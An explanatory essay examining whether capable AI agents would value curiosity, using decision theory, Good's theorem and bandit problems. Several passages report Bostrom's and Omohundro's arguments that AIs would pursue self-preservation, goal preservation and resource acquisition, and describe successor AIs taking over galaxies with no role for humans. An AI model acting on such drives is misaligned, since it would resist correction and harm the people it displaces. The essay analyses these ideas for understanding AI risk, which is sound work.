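# Whether Advanced Agents Would Converge on Curiosity, Novelty-Seeking and Love of Complexity

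## The claim that any capable agent would be curious

Some writers on the long-term future expect humanity to have a successor, either a single artificial mind or a civilisation of them, that will decide what happens to the Earth, the solar system and eventually the galaxies beyond. They disagree about what a successor would do and whether a human observer would think the result worth having. A popular answer is that any successor would be curious, because no mind could become so capable without a love of learning. The future it made would therefore be full of discovery, whatever else it wanted.

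In *Falling Walls* (2017), written for Scientific American, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratories developed some of the neural networks behind modern AI, describes a hopeful future in which curious AIs that invent their own goals leave for space, where most of the resources are. Their self-replicating factories transform the solar system, then the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, then the rest of the reachable universe within billions of years. Many kinds of AI compete and collaborate. Humans play no significant role, and Schmidhuber thinks that is fine because he sees human civilisation as one step on the universe's path "towards higher complexity".

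*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a very different successor, one that wants to eat cheesecake, the tastier the better. It cannot calculate the best recipe in advance, so it spends a million years and an entire galaxy trying every plausible kind once. When it expects almost no improvement from further trials, it turns all the remaining galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it has found and eats only that kind until the end of time. It knows that a human would find this dull and does not care. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a real AI to want cheesecake; they chose a simple want to make the logic easy to follow.

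Both successors are enormously capable, and both explore. Once exploring no longer helps them achieve any other goal, the cheesecake eater stops, but Schmidhuber's AIs continue.

### Ends, means and convergence

A woman opens a car door so that she can get in and drive to the shops. Opening the door has *instrumental value* for her because she wants to do it only as a way to get something else. If she drives to the coast to swim, and wants to swim for its own sake, then swimming has *final value* for her (many authors say "terminal value"). Yudkowsky and Soares use the car door to show how odd it would be to turn a means into an end on purpose. A drug that made people love opening car doors would not help them buy groceries, and some of them might stand there opening and closing the door.

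A value is *convergent* if most capable agents arrive at it, whatever their final values and however they came to exist. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that several instrumental values are convergent in roughly this sense. Staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving one's technology and acquiring resources would each help an agent achieve almost any final goal. He expects agents to value many kinds of information for the same reason. But he sees no general reason for an agent to seek knowledge that is useless to it, and points out that an agent with a reliable expert to consult may want little knowledge of its own.

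The clause about how agents came to exist is important. Bostrom would not be very surprised to meet an intelligent alien that cared about food, injury and its offspring, since evolution would have shaped it too. An artificial mind need not care about any of those things. So finding that curiosity is common among intelligent animals, on Earth or elsewhere, would be good evidence about evolution but much weaker evidence about what engineers will build.

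Few people in this dispute deny that capable agents with very different goals would tend to seek information as a means to those goals. They disagree about whether such agents would also value learning for its own sake. The sceptics start from Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human one, could therefore care only about calculating the decimals of pi.

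Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and much depends on this definition. He borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational in some richer sense, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom admits some exceptions. For example, a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A later paper, whose abstract appears on the forum LessWrong as *Arguing orthogonality published form*, defends a narrower version of his view in three steps: superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist; humans who could build a human-level AI could give it any of an extremely broad range of goals; and the same goes for any superintelligence that humans could build, directly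 or indirectly.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, an incurious superintelligence could exist, but most superintelligences might still be curious. Someone could accept the thesis and still believe that every practical way of making a capable mind instils a love of learning. Bostrom concludes only that we cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share the final values people associate with wisdom, and scientific curiosity is his first example. He adds that a single simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would probably be easier to build in than human-like values. Yudkowsky and Soares, writing in the age of large trained networks, expect an AI's actual preferences to be wildly complex and only loosely related to its training, so their doubts about curiosity do not depend on the AI having a simple goal.

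### Three senses of curiosity

The word "curiosity" covers several things, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together. Soares, in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, separates them:

- Curiosity as *behaviour*: noticing a surprise, attending to it, and working at it until one has an explanation.
- Curiosity as a *drive*: the urge that causes this behaviour in humans, and that evolution gave them because the behaviour paid.
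- Curiosity as an *end*: investigation that a mind values for its own sake.

Thorough investigation, a drive to find things out, and valuing inquiry as an end can occur separately. An auditor who reads nine hundred invoices to find one forgery investigates thoroughly but may have no wish to know about invoices. Someone who reads gossip at midnight and wishes she could stop has the drive but does not value what she learns. An astronomer who wants to know how the universe began, even if the answer were of no use to anybody, values the inquiry as an end.

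Soares says he regularly meets economists, longevity researchers and technologists who mistakenly reason that an AI will surely be curious as humans are, because a mind that isn't curious cannot learn. The premise is plausible if it is about curious behaviour, but the conclusion promises something about the far future only if the AI values curiosity as an end. Soares points out that an AI also has to survive to do its job (he borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead), yet it need not fear death. It can work out that a truck would prevent it from fetching the coffee, and discard plans that involve walking in front of trucks. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent goal among people today because it averts trouble that would get in the way of most other goals, though nobody would say that people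 have a drive to do it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the claim rests on a false dilemma between enjoying discovery and never investigating anything. A mind can also investigate because it has concluded that doing so is useful. If joy were the only possible motive, a superintelligence that lacked it would surely add it to itself. But a mind that already investigates for practical reasons gets the same benefit, so it has no reason to acquire the feeling.

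The logic is hard to dispute, since an agent can need a behaviour without valuing it as an end. What AIs will actually be like is a separate question, and Soares says only that he suspects the conclusion is false. He and Yudkowsky also allow that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, may get some useful strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did.

Two readers who replied to Soares's post disagree about whether any capable agent would be curious. One expects powerful minds to have curiosity drives by default. This reader grants that a finished superintelligence could plan its way to investigating, but argues that something has to get it that far, and that a built-in reward for learning lets a system improve its models and abilities through free self-play. The other thinks curiosity solves problems particular to animals. It helps only if the animal can remember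 what it finds, can act on it, and lives long enough to benefit from the learning, in a world that is neither predictable throughout nor hopelessly random. Robots that pool their experience avoid some of these constraints. Each robot could commit to one hypothesis about the world until it succeeded or destroyed itself, and the shared model would learn from the result, so the fleet would investigate very effectively even though no individual robot was curious.

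### Novelty and complexity

An agent could have curiosity, a taste for novelty or a love of complexity without the other two, though people who hope for an interesting successor to humanity often promise all three together. Curiosity is a desire to understand. Novelty-seeking is a desire for things one has not met before, and its counterpart is boredom, an aversion to repetition that teaches nothing new. Love of complexity is a desire for rich structure to exist, whether or not anyone studies it.

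Psychologists make a similar distinction within human learning. A 2024 Scientific American article, *How the Science of Curiosity Boosts Learning*, distinguished a preference for novelty from a wish to reduce uncertainty, and described curiosity proper as a more complicated urge that often focuses on things people already know a little about. Researchers who model curiosity on computers divide it further. *Merits of Curiosity*, a simulation study by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, lists novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment as separate notions. Roughly, novelty is how seldom an agent has met something, surprise is how badly it failed to predict it, information gain is how much its beliefs change as a result, and empowerment is how much control it has over what happens next.

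A number theorist who spends forty years on one conjecture is intensely curious but has little appetite for novelty. A man who flicks through television channels all evening wants novelty but may not want to understand anything he sees. Someone who owns an old forest, leaves it alone and never learns the names of its trees may love its complexity as much as any botanist does.

The last of these differences matters most for the far future, because an agent can stop being curious about something once it understands it. Schmidhuber expects some AIs to stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". An agent that loved complexity would still want the forest to exist after learning everything about it. Curiosity could even work against complexity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that an agent whose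 mission is to understand the universe could make the universe easier to understand, and that most ways of doing so are things nobody would want.

### The claim as a chain

With these distinctions in place, the claim that a capable successor would be curious, and its future interesting, comes apart into five steps.

1. Capable agents need information, because an agent with almost any goal does better when it knows more about the world it acts in.
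2. They go on needing it, and do not reach a point at which they know all that their goals require.
3. They come to want it for itself, so that they would keep learning even if it stopped being useful.
4. The wanting survives competition with agents that spend nothing on it, and it does not run dry for lack of anything left to learn.
5. What it produces is worth having, by human standards or by standards that humans could come to respect.

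Sceptics mostly accept that capable agents need information but dispute the conclusions drawn from this. The sea squirt, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote, is a natural counterexample to the claim that the need lasts. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

A lasting need to learn and a desire to learn for its own sake can partly substitute for each other. If useful discoveries never ran out, an agent with no love of learning would keep investigating forever, and a human observer might hardly notice what was missing. If they do run out, only an agent that wants to learn for its own sake will continue. The cheesecake eater has neither the lasting need nor the desire.

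Long chains are also weaker than they seem. Someone who gives each of five steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). These numbers are only an illustration. A curious future could also come about if designers deliberately built curiosity in, which Bostrom thinks may be possible, but a developer who had not made that effort could not count on that outcome.

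### Who holds each side, and what turns on it

Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the most practical argument for the hopeful side, which is that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will not become as smart as AIs that have it. This argument is about how minds become capable, and a free AI could still set itself a dull goal. The essayist Venkatesh Rao, in *Intelligence Reconsidered*, makes curiosity part of intelligence by defining intelligence as the capacity to enjoy thought. But a joyless planner could still take over the galaxies, even if it did not count as intelligent under his definition. The philosopher Nick Land rejects orthogonality, which he describes, in a passage that Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, as the claim that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence". Land holds that the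 will to think, including about one's own values, is the drive that lasts, because a mind that chose to stay stupid would probably lose to one that did not. Elon Musk is also on the hopeful side. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that an AI bent on understanding the universe would keep humanity because people are more interesting than rocks.

On the other side, Bostrom argues that we cannot assume a superintelligence would be curious, and Soares argues that a behaviour can be useful to an agent without the agent valuing it for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares together think a superintelligence would most likely investigate things only as a means to other goals. Mowshowitz replies to Musk that even an AI that wanted interesting things could probably make something more interesting than people.

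The dispute affects how quickly some people want to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares report that one of the most common arguments for rushing has long been that such a mind would surely have human-like desires, including a love of novelty, and would bring about a golden age. If curiosity and the things it leads to came with capability, humanity could hand over the future without first settling what its successor ought to want, and the successor would still be worthy in at least one respect. If they do not, nearly everything depends on the particular values the successor starts with, and greater capability would only make a dull successor pursue its goals more thoroughly. Even a curious successor might treat people badly, or have no place for them, as in Schmidhuber's galaxy. Anyone who calls it worthy must also decide how much an interesting universe is worth with hardly any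 humans in it.

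## What information is worth to an agent with other goals

An agent that wants cheesecake, or the digits of pi, will often do better if it gathers information before it acts. Decision theorists can calculate how much better, and the calculation shows why agents with very different goals would all investigate the world and which facts each would not bother to learn.

### The price of an answer

Suppose an agent must choose between two acts. The safe act yields 60 units of whatever the agent wants. The risky act yields 100 if some fact about the world holds and nothing otherwise, and the agent thinks the two cases equally likely. On average the risky act yields 50, so the agent chooses the safe act.

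Now suppose somebody offers to tell the agent the truth before it chooses. Half the time it will hear that the risky act will succeed, and collect 100. Otherwise it will take the safe 60. Its average rises from 60 to 80, so the answer is worth 20 to it, and it should be willing to give up any amount below that to get it.

The *value of information* is this difference: what the agent expects from its best act after learning, minus what it expects from its best act now. In symbols:

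Value of information = Σₖ P(eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | eₖ) − maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ)

The e's are the answers the agent might get, and P(eₖ) is how likely it thinks each answer is. The A's are the acts it can choose. EU is expected utility, or how well the agent expects an act to turn out by its own goals, and "max" takes the EU of the best act. The formula doesn't depend on what those goals are, which is why the argument covers so many agents.

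The value changes with the odds:

| Chance that the risky act pays | Expected from best act now | Expected after learning | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 60.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 60% | 60 | 84 | 24 |
| 99% | 99 | 99.6 | 0.6 |

The agent is most uncertain about the fact when the odds are even, but the answer is worth most when its probability is 60 per cent, where the two acts look equally good. An agent that simply enjoyed settling open questions would prefer to ask at even odds.

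At 99 per cent, the answer is worth only 0.6, so few people would bother to ask. But if the same fact governs 1,000 such choices, the answer is worth 600, or 20,000 at even odds. An agent that planned to do one thing across a whole galaxy would therefore have good reason to check even very small doubts first.

### Why free evidence should not hurt

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. His example, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, was a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that and much else about the race. Ayer was attacking the theory that probability is a logical relation between a statement and the evidence for it. Both probabilities are correct under that theory, but anyone betting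 on the race would want the one based on all the evidence.

The British mathematician I. J. Good answered him in 1967 with a three-page note. Good proved that if looking takes no time or other resources, an ideally rational agent always expects to do at least as well by looking and then choosing as by choosing straight away. It expects to do strictly better unless the same act would be best whatever it saw. Before Good, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had written a similar proof in two unpublished pages, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931, and the statistician L. J. Savage had proved a version in 1954.

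The proof is short. An agent that chooses now must pick one act to cover every answer it might have received. An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each answer, and since it may still pick the same act every time, the extra freedom cannot make it worse off. In symbols:

maxⱼ Σₖ P(eₖ) EU(Aⱼ | eₖ) ≤ Σₖ P(eₖ) maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | eₖ)

The left side is the value of choosing now, because an agent's present estimate of an act's value is the average of the estimates it expects to have after each answer. The right side is the value of learning the answer before choosing. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

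The philosophers Ahmed and Salow illustrate the same step in *Don't Look Now*. A government wants to raise national income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or give each state the regime that suits it best. The tailored scheme does at least as well as the uniform one in every state, so it does at least as well in total. The states correspond to the possible answers, and their populations to the probabilities.

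The guarantee covers only expected value. A free tip on a horse may be wrong, and the listener may lose money he would otherwise have kept. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem from conclusive evidence to evidence that only makes something more probable. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, showed that it holds for any change of belief that the agent regards beforehand as genuine learning. That can include changes that come from thinking alone, so the theorem gives agents a reason to reflect as well as to gather evidence.

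### Where the theorem fails

The theorem applies only when information is free of every kind of cost. Ahmed and Salow list money, time and lost opportunities, and point out that Good never told anyone to read everything on a subject before writing about it. When looking costs something, the agent should look only if the information is worth more than it costs. A successor with a galaxy's resources could look a great many times, but it would still have no reason to look when the cost is 1 and the answer is worth 0.6.

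Good's proof also assumes that observing the world doesn't change it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also trust its future self to reason and choose well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst act available. Neither has any reason to want the evidence. Ahmed and Salow mention more ordinary faults with the same effect, such as forgetfulness and wishful thinking.

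Some agents prefer not to have certain information. Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who prefers the novel for its suspense. A free plot summary would spoil the suspense, so he sensibly declines to read the summary.

Information can also leave an agent worse off when others can predict its choices. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence either way, and has put a dollar in that box. Somebody who saw her do it hands you a note naming the box, and you are 90 per cent sure the note is right. If you ignore the note, you will take the box she predicted and get the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it and expect only 90 cents. Bostrom makes the general point in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* that the standard model assumes other agents cannot see inside the agent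 that is learning.

A further exception can arise when an agent follows *evidential decision theory*, ranking its acts by how good the news would be that it had done them. Suppose a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box and leave an open box holding a thousand. The agent leaves the thousand, since doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Skyrms then has the predictor offer it a free look inside the closed box. The agent refuses because it knows that after looking it would take both boxes, whatever it saw, and that the predictor would have foreseen this and left the closed box empty.

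Ahmed and Salow have an odder case, an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of sixty directions. At a glance you can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If it points at 53, you can tell only that it points at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. So whenever the hand is at an odd position you will think the number is probably even, and whenever it is at an even position you will think the number is probably odd. Suppose somebody sells two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar. Without looking, you would refuse both. After a glance, you would think one of them worth 67 cents and buy it, and it would always lose. The example assumes that you cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance gave you, since otherwise you could work out where the hand was. Many philosophers would reject that assumption, and Ahmed and Salow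 claim only that it is not obviously false.

These cases show that the theorem does not hold for every agent in every situation, but they do much less to undermine the idea that capable agents would investigate most things that matter to them. The predictor cases require a second mind that foresees the agent's choices, so they would matter most to a successor that dealt with agents as capable as itself. None of the cases gives an agent a reason to avoid learning how stars burn. The time and resources that investigation takes would limit it much more than these cases do.

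### Inventive machines

One early argument that AIs of every kind would be creative came from Steve Omohundro, whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on AI that improves itself. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) begins with the waste caused by circular preferences. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and burn fuel for nothing. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would find and remove such faults, whatever its original design, until it behaved much like the rational agent of economics textbooks.

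Some exceptions to Good's theorem involve bad reasoning, which a self-improving agent might correct. Omohundro recalls a bird that attacked its own reflection in his family's car bumper every day for a month. Evolution had not corrected this behavior because the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. He says a self-improving system would look ahead for such situations. If he is right, an advanced agent that handled evidence badly would try to fix the fault, and would then gain from gathering evidence as Good's ideal agent does. He argues for this but does not demonstrate it, and the repair would itself use resources.

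Omohundro expected almost any goal that benefits from more resources to produce four drives: to use resources efficiently, to survive, to acquire more, and to be creative. By creativity he meant a search for new subgoals that would increase the agent's utility. He wrote in the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) that this drive leads to new concepts, algorithms, theorems, devices and processes. The other three drives worried him, since an AI with only those might behave like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". He thought creativity pushed in a much more human direction and could give rise to music, love and poetry.

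Omohundro's premises imply that an agent would invent new algorithms and devices, because a chess machine with better algorithms wins more games. Poetry is harder to derive from them. The LessWrong Wiki's summary of his views, in *Basic AI drives*, names signalling as a particularly rich source of creativity. Signalling is display meant to influence others, like a peacock's tail, and it might well produce elaborate and beautiful things. But it needs an audience, and a single successor in control of everything would have none. In the abstract of a later paper, Omohundro lists six drives, including efficiency and self-improvement but not creativity.

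Bostrom, who includes *cognitive enhancement*, or thinking better, among his convergent instrumental values, is more cautious. He thinks the motive to improve its thinking would be enormously strong for an agent with nearly unlimited goals that could become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might gain control of the whole future, so almost any sacrifice for greater intelligence would be worthwhile. In other situations the motive might be weaker. An agent with slightly inconsistent beliefs could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never expects to meet one, or never bets, it has little reason to make those beliefs consistent.

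### Answers that change nothing

Information is worth nothing when no possible answer would change what the agent does. Even evidence that bears directly on the choice can be worth nothing. In the original example at even odds, the agent might be offered a test that is right 80 per cent of the time instead of the truth. After a good result the risky act is worth 80, so the agent takes it, and after a bad result it takes the safe 60. The test is therefore worth 10. A test that is right 55 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because a good result raises the value of the risky act only to 55 and the agent takes the safe 60 whatever the result.

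For an agent with narrow goals, much of the universe is like that weak test. An agent that wanted only to calculate pi might study chip design and astrophysics, since it would need computers and power, but never wonder who carved a particular statue. Omohundro applies the same reasoning to memory, arguing that a rational system keeps a memory only to make better decisions later. It would store in full what it had learned about tigers, compress less important experiences, and deliberately discard those that will never be useful again.

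Bostrom describes a case that goes the other way. Suppose an agent wants only to make 32 paperclips, and makes them. It cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it checks again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do and checking uses up nothing it values, it will go on checking and acquiring resources to check with. It might become an extremely thorough investigator without learning anything a human would want to know.

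### The odd patch of dirt

One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery before making it. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this objection in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Suppose you notice an odd patch of dirt. You have no reason to think it matters, but you dig out of curiosity and find buried treasure. It seems that a machine with no delight in the unknown would have walked past.

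They reply that human hunches about what to investigate already follow a rough estimate of what tends to be useful. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes people very curious, discoloured ground makes them slightly curious, and waking to find a hand still attached to the wrist doesn't make them curious at all. A mind without such feelings could study cases in which idle investigation had proved useful, form the general idea of information that turns out to be useful for reasons nobody could foresee, and seek such information as a policy. It might always investigate squawks, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging took little effort. The textbook formula adds up the benefits of particular answers, but an agent can also estimate how often things of a certain kind turn out to matter.

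Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent expects to pass 100,000 odd patches of ground. It thinks there is an even chance that one patch in a thousand hides something worth 5,000, and an even chance that none of them hides anything. Digging up a patch costs 4. A patch is worth 2.5 on average, so an agent that expected to meet only one should walk past it. But if the agent digs up the first 1,000, it expects to lose about 1,500 and has about a 32 per cent chance of finding treasure. If it finds some, it will know that digging is worthwhile on average, and it can expect a profit of about 99,000 from the other 99,000 patches. The expected gain from the trial is therefore roughly 30,000. An agent with no interest in the patches themselves would still dig up a thousand of them, even though it would expect a loss on each one considered alone. The next section covers how long such trials remain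 worthwhile.

So in principle an agent can calculate whether a hunch is worth following. In practice it has to find the odds, which also takes effort. For a mind with little time or computing power, a simple urge to poke at odd things may take less effort than an estimate. Whether evolution or training turns the behaviour into such an urge is a separate question. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would do better with the estimate. Human curiosity took shape long before science existed and is badly tuned to the modern world. People enjoyed the story that Thor throws lightning when he is angry, while students are often bored by the far more useful mathematics that explains lightning. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that began with a drive to explore might replace it with something more efficient. They have shown that a mind could investigate by estimating what information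 is worth. Their view that a superintelligence most likely would do so rests on the general pressure towards efficiency, and they offer no experimental support for it.

This reasoning cannot show that agents would love learning, because the standard model assumes, as Bostrom notes, that knowledge has no final value. The agent in Good's proof investigates only because an answer can lead to a better choice. The proof therefore supports curious behaviour in agents that need not value knowledge for its own sake. An agent that loved learning would behave in much the same way while the answers were useful, but it would also pay more for information than its other goals justified. For example, it would offer more than 20 for the truth about the risky act, or buy the test that is right 55 per cent of the time.

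## When exploring stops paying

An agent that digs up a thousand patches of ground to see whether digging is useful must at some point stop testing and use what it has learned. When it should stop depends on how much time it has left and how good the untried options might be. Both factors matter for a *mature superintelligence*, an agent far more capable than humans that has already found nearly all the technology useful to its goals. The claim that capable agents still need information depends on whether such an agent still benefits from exploring.

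### A million meals

Mathematicians call this the *bandit problem*, after the nickname for slot machines, "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines without knowing each one's average payout. Each pull gives him a payout and some information about that machine. He is *exploring* when he pulls a lever to find out how good a machine is, and *exploiting* when he pulls the lever of the best one he has found so far. He has a limited number of pulls, so each one he uses to explore is one he can't use on the best machine he knows.

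Luck makes the calculation hard, since a good machine can pay badly for an hour. A simpler case leaves luck out. Suppose an agent will eat N meals, cares only about their total quality, and has more recipes than meals. Each recipe has a fixed quality, equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and one taste reveals it. The agent decides beforehand to try m different recipes and then eat the best one at every remaining meal.

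A trial meal has an average quality of 1/2. The best of m recipes has an average quality of m/(m + 1), which is 0.5 for one recipe, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for ninety-nine. So the agent expects a total of:

m × 1/2 + (N − m) × m/(m + 1)

This total is largest when m = √(2(N + 1)) − 1, or about the square root of 2N. *Feynman's Restaurant Problem* (2022), a blog post about a tourist choosing where to eat, derives the same formula for restaurants ranked from worst to best. The formula doesn't depend on the number of restaurants, as long as the city has more of them than the tourist has days.

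The square root comes from comparing what the agent loses and gains from one more trial. After m trials, its best recipe has a quality close to 1, so trying a new one loses nearly half a unit of quality on average. That trial also raises the quality of its best recipe by about 1/m² on average, and the agent gets this improvement at each of the roughly N remaining meals. Another trial is therefore worthwhile while N/m² is more than 1/2, which holds until m reaches √(2N).

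| Meals in the agent's future | Recipes it should try | Share of its meals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 1,400 | 0.14% |
| 1 trillion | 1.4 million | 0.00014% |

An agent with a longer future explores more in total but spends a smaller share of its time exploring. The agent with a trillion meals tries far more recipes than any human cook has, then makes one of them for the remaining 99.9999 per cent of its meals. It loses little by stopping so soon. Even with only a million meals, an agent that knew the perfect recipe from the start would do just 0.14 per cent better than one that had to explore.

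The agent also gains nothing by spreading its trials out. Michael Gottlieb, who devised a version of this puzzle in 2004, points out in *Feynman's restaurant problem* that no ordering beats eating all the new dishes first, since the earlier a good recipe is found, the more meals it improves. This arithmetic therefore cannot justify trying a new dish every Friday for life. According to the 2022 blog post, nobody in their right mind would follow the optimal strategy, because people get tired of eating in the same place. It suggests letting a restaurant's rating depend on how often the tourist has been there. He would then vary his meals forever, but only because his preferences would now include a dislike of repetition.

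### How good might the next one be?

The physicist Richard Feynman worked on a better version of the problem in the late 1970s, when his friend Ralph Leighton couldn't decide between his favourite dish and something new at a Thai restaurant. For decades, nobody could follow Feynman's handwritten solution. Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026), in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, deciphered the notes and proved that his solution was right.

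Feynman's diner decides as he goes whether to keep trying new dishes. With n meals left, he settles on the best dish so far if its quality exceeds √n/(√n + 1), and otherwise tries another. With a million meals left, the threshold is about 0.999, and only one dish in a thousand exceeds it. He should therefore expect to try about 1,000 dishes, compared with 1,400 for a diner who fixes the number in advance. He might stop after the first, and he has about a 5 per cent chance of still searching after 3,000.

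Everything so far assumes that quality has a ceiling and that recipes near the ceiling are as common as any others. Christian and colleagues also solved the problem for other assumptions. In one, quality has no ceiling, but each extra unit of it makes a recipe about 2.7 times rarer (an exponential distribution). In another, called a power law, excellent recipes are rare but much less so. One recipe in a hundred is at least ten times as good as the worst, and one in ten thousand is at least a hundred times as good. Their threshold in that case is √n + 1, so an agent with a million meals left holds out for a recipe about a thousand times as good as the worst. The thresholds imply these average shares of a future spent on trials:

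| How quality varies | Share of a million meals | Share of a trillion meals |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Exponential | 8% | 4% |
| Power law | 40% | 40% |

The last row matters most for the hopeful side. An agent whose goals had this shape would spend two fifths of its existence searching, however long it lived, even without any love of learning. The sceptical conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about the world as well as an argument about rationality. Either good options must quickly become rare as they get better, or their quality must have a ceiling. A ceiling seems likely for many physical goals, since no method can get more energy out of a star than the star contains. A power law with a ceiling behaves like one without it only until the agent gets near the top. The thresholds also assume that the agent knows how quality varies. A real agent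 would have to find that out, which gives it another reason to explore early.

Christian and colleagues then gave the problem to 2,520 people. Each participant chose restaurants in an imaginary city for 7, 14 or 28 nights and earned a bonus proportional to the total score. Most people steadily lowered the score they would settle for as the nights ran out, and they scored nearly as well as Feynman's rule would have. They also explored more in the first few nights than this steady decline would predict. The researchers suggest that people who face the task only once may be reluctant to commit to the first good place they find, which would explain the extra exploration without a taste for novelty. In two earlier experiments, people repeated similar tasks and did not show this extra early exploration.

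### Stopping before the best is found

Many agents care less about later rewards than earlier ones, which economists call *discounting*. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward at the next step counts 90 per cent as much as one now, and the reward after that counts 81 per cent as much. A gambler who might have to leave the casino at any moment would discount later winnings in much the same way.

For such agents, the statisticians Gittins and Jones solved the bandit problem with random payoffs in 1974. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, call the Gittins-Jones theorem perhaps the most powerful result in the field. It applies when the levers are independent of one another, the discount factor is constant and the game has no fixed end. For each lever separately, the agent finds the guaranteed payment per turn that would be just as attractive as playing that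 lever with the right to switch to the payment at any time. That payment is the lever's *Gittins index*, and the best policy is always to pull the lever with the highest index. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, describes the method as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one, and notes that most problems with more complicated rules have no such convenient solution.

Take a lever that either pays 1 every time or never pays at all, so that one pull settles the matter. If the chance that it pays is p and the discount factor is γ, its index is p/(1 − (1 − p)γ). Suppose p is only 1 per cent:

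| Discount factor | Average payment from one pull | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

The gap between the last two columns is how much reward the agent would give up to learn about the lever. When the alternative is a lever that reliably gives a reward of 0.6, the agent with a discount factor of 0.999 tries the unknown lever immediately. The agent with a discount factor of 0.99 never tries it, even though it knows there is a 1% chance that it is giving up a higher reward forever.

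*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) reaches the same conclusion about a seller who does not know how many customers will buy at each price and can learn only by charging a price and watching what happens. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn which price earns more. Suppose a high price would earn more, but the seller tries it during a few quiet weeks, concludes that customers dislike it, and switches to a low price. While she charges the low price she learns nothing more about the high one, so nothing corrects her mistake. Her choice is still rational, because by her own estimate another experiment would cost more than it was likely to bring in. Later economists extended the finding to sellers with a much wider choice of prices.

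Patience makes this kind of mistake rarer. In the example above, the doubtful lever's index approaches 1 as the discount factor does, so a very patient agent tests almost anything that might turn out best. A superintelligence planning for billions of years might be extremely patient. But patience only delays the point at which an agent stops exploring. The cake-eating agent with a trillion meals does not discount at all, and it still stops exploring after about a millionth of them.

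### Paperclips and boredom

Yudkowsky applied this reasoning in an essay on boredom, where he imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it does a lot of research into better ways to harvest stars and make clips, always using the best method it has found so far. As the research yields less, it thinks less and manufactures more, until it does almost nothing except make paperclips by one method. It never gets bored, because its goal requires it to keep repeating the best method. Yudkowsky added that trying things out is often a poor way to explore, and that an intelligent agent would do much of its searching by abstract thought.

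Human boredom works differently. People tire of playing one level of a video game over and over, but not of breathing or drawing conclusions from evidence. Yudkowsky says they want a steady trickle of novelty at a level between the tiny routines that keep them alive and the general habits of mind that make them who they are. He thinks people want this novelty for its own sake, and he warns against assuming that every rational agent gets bored just because every rational agent must sometimes explore.

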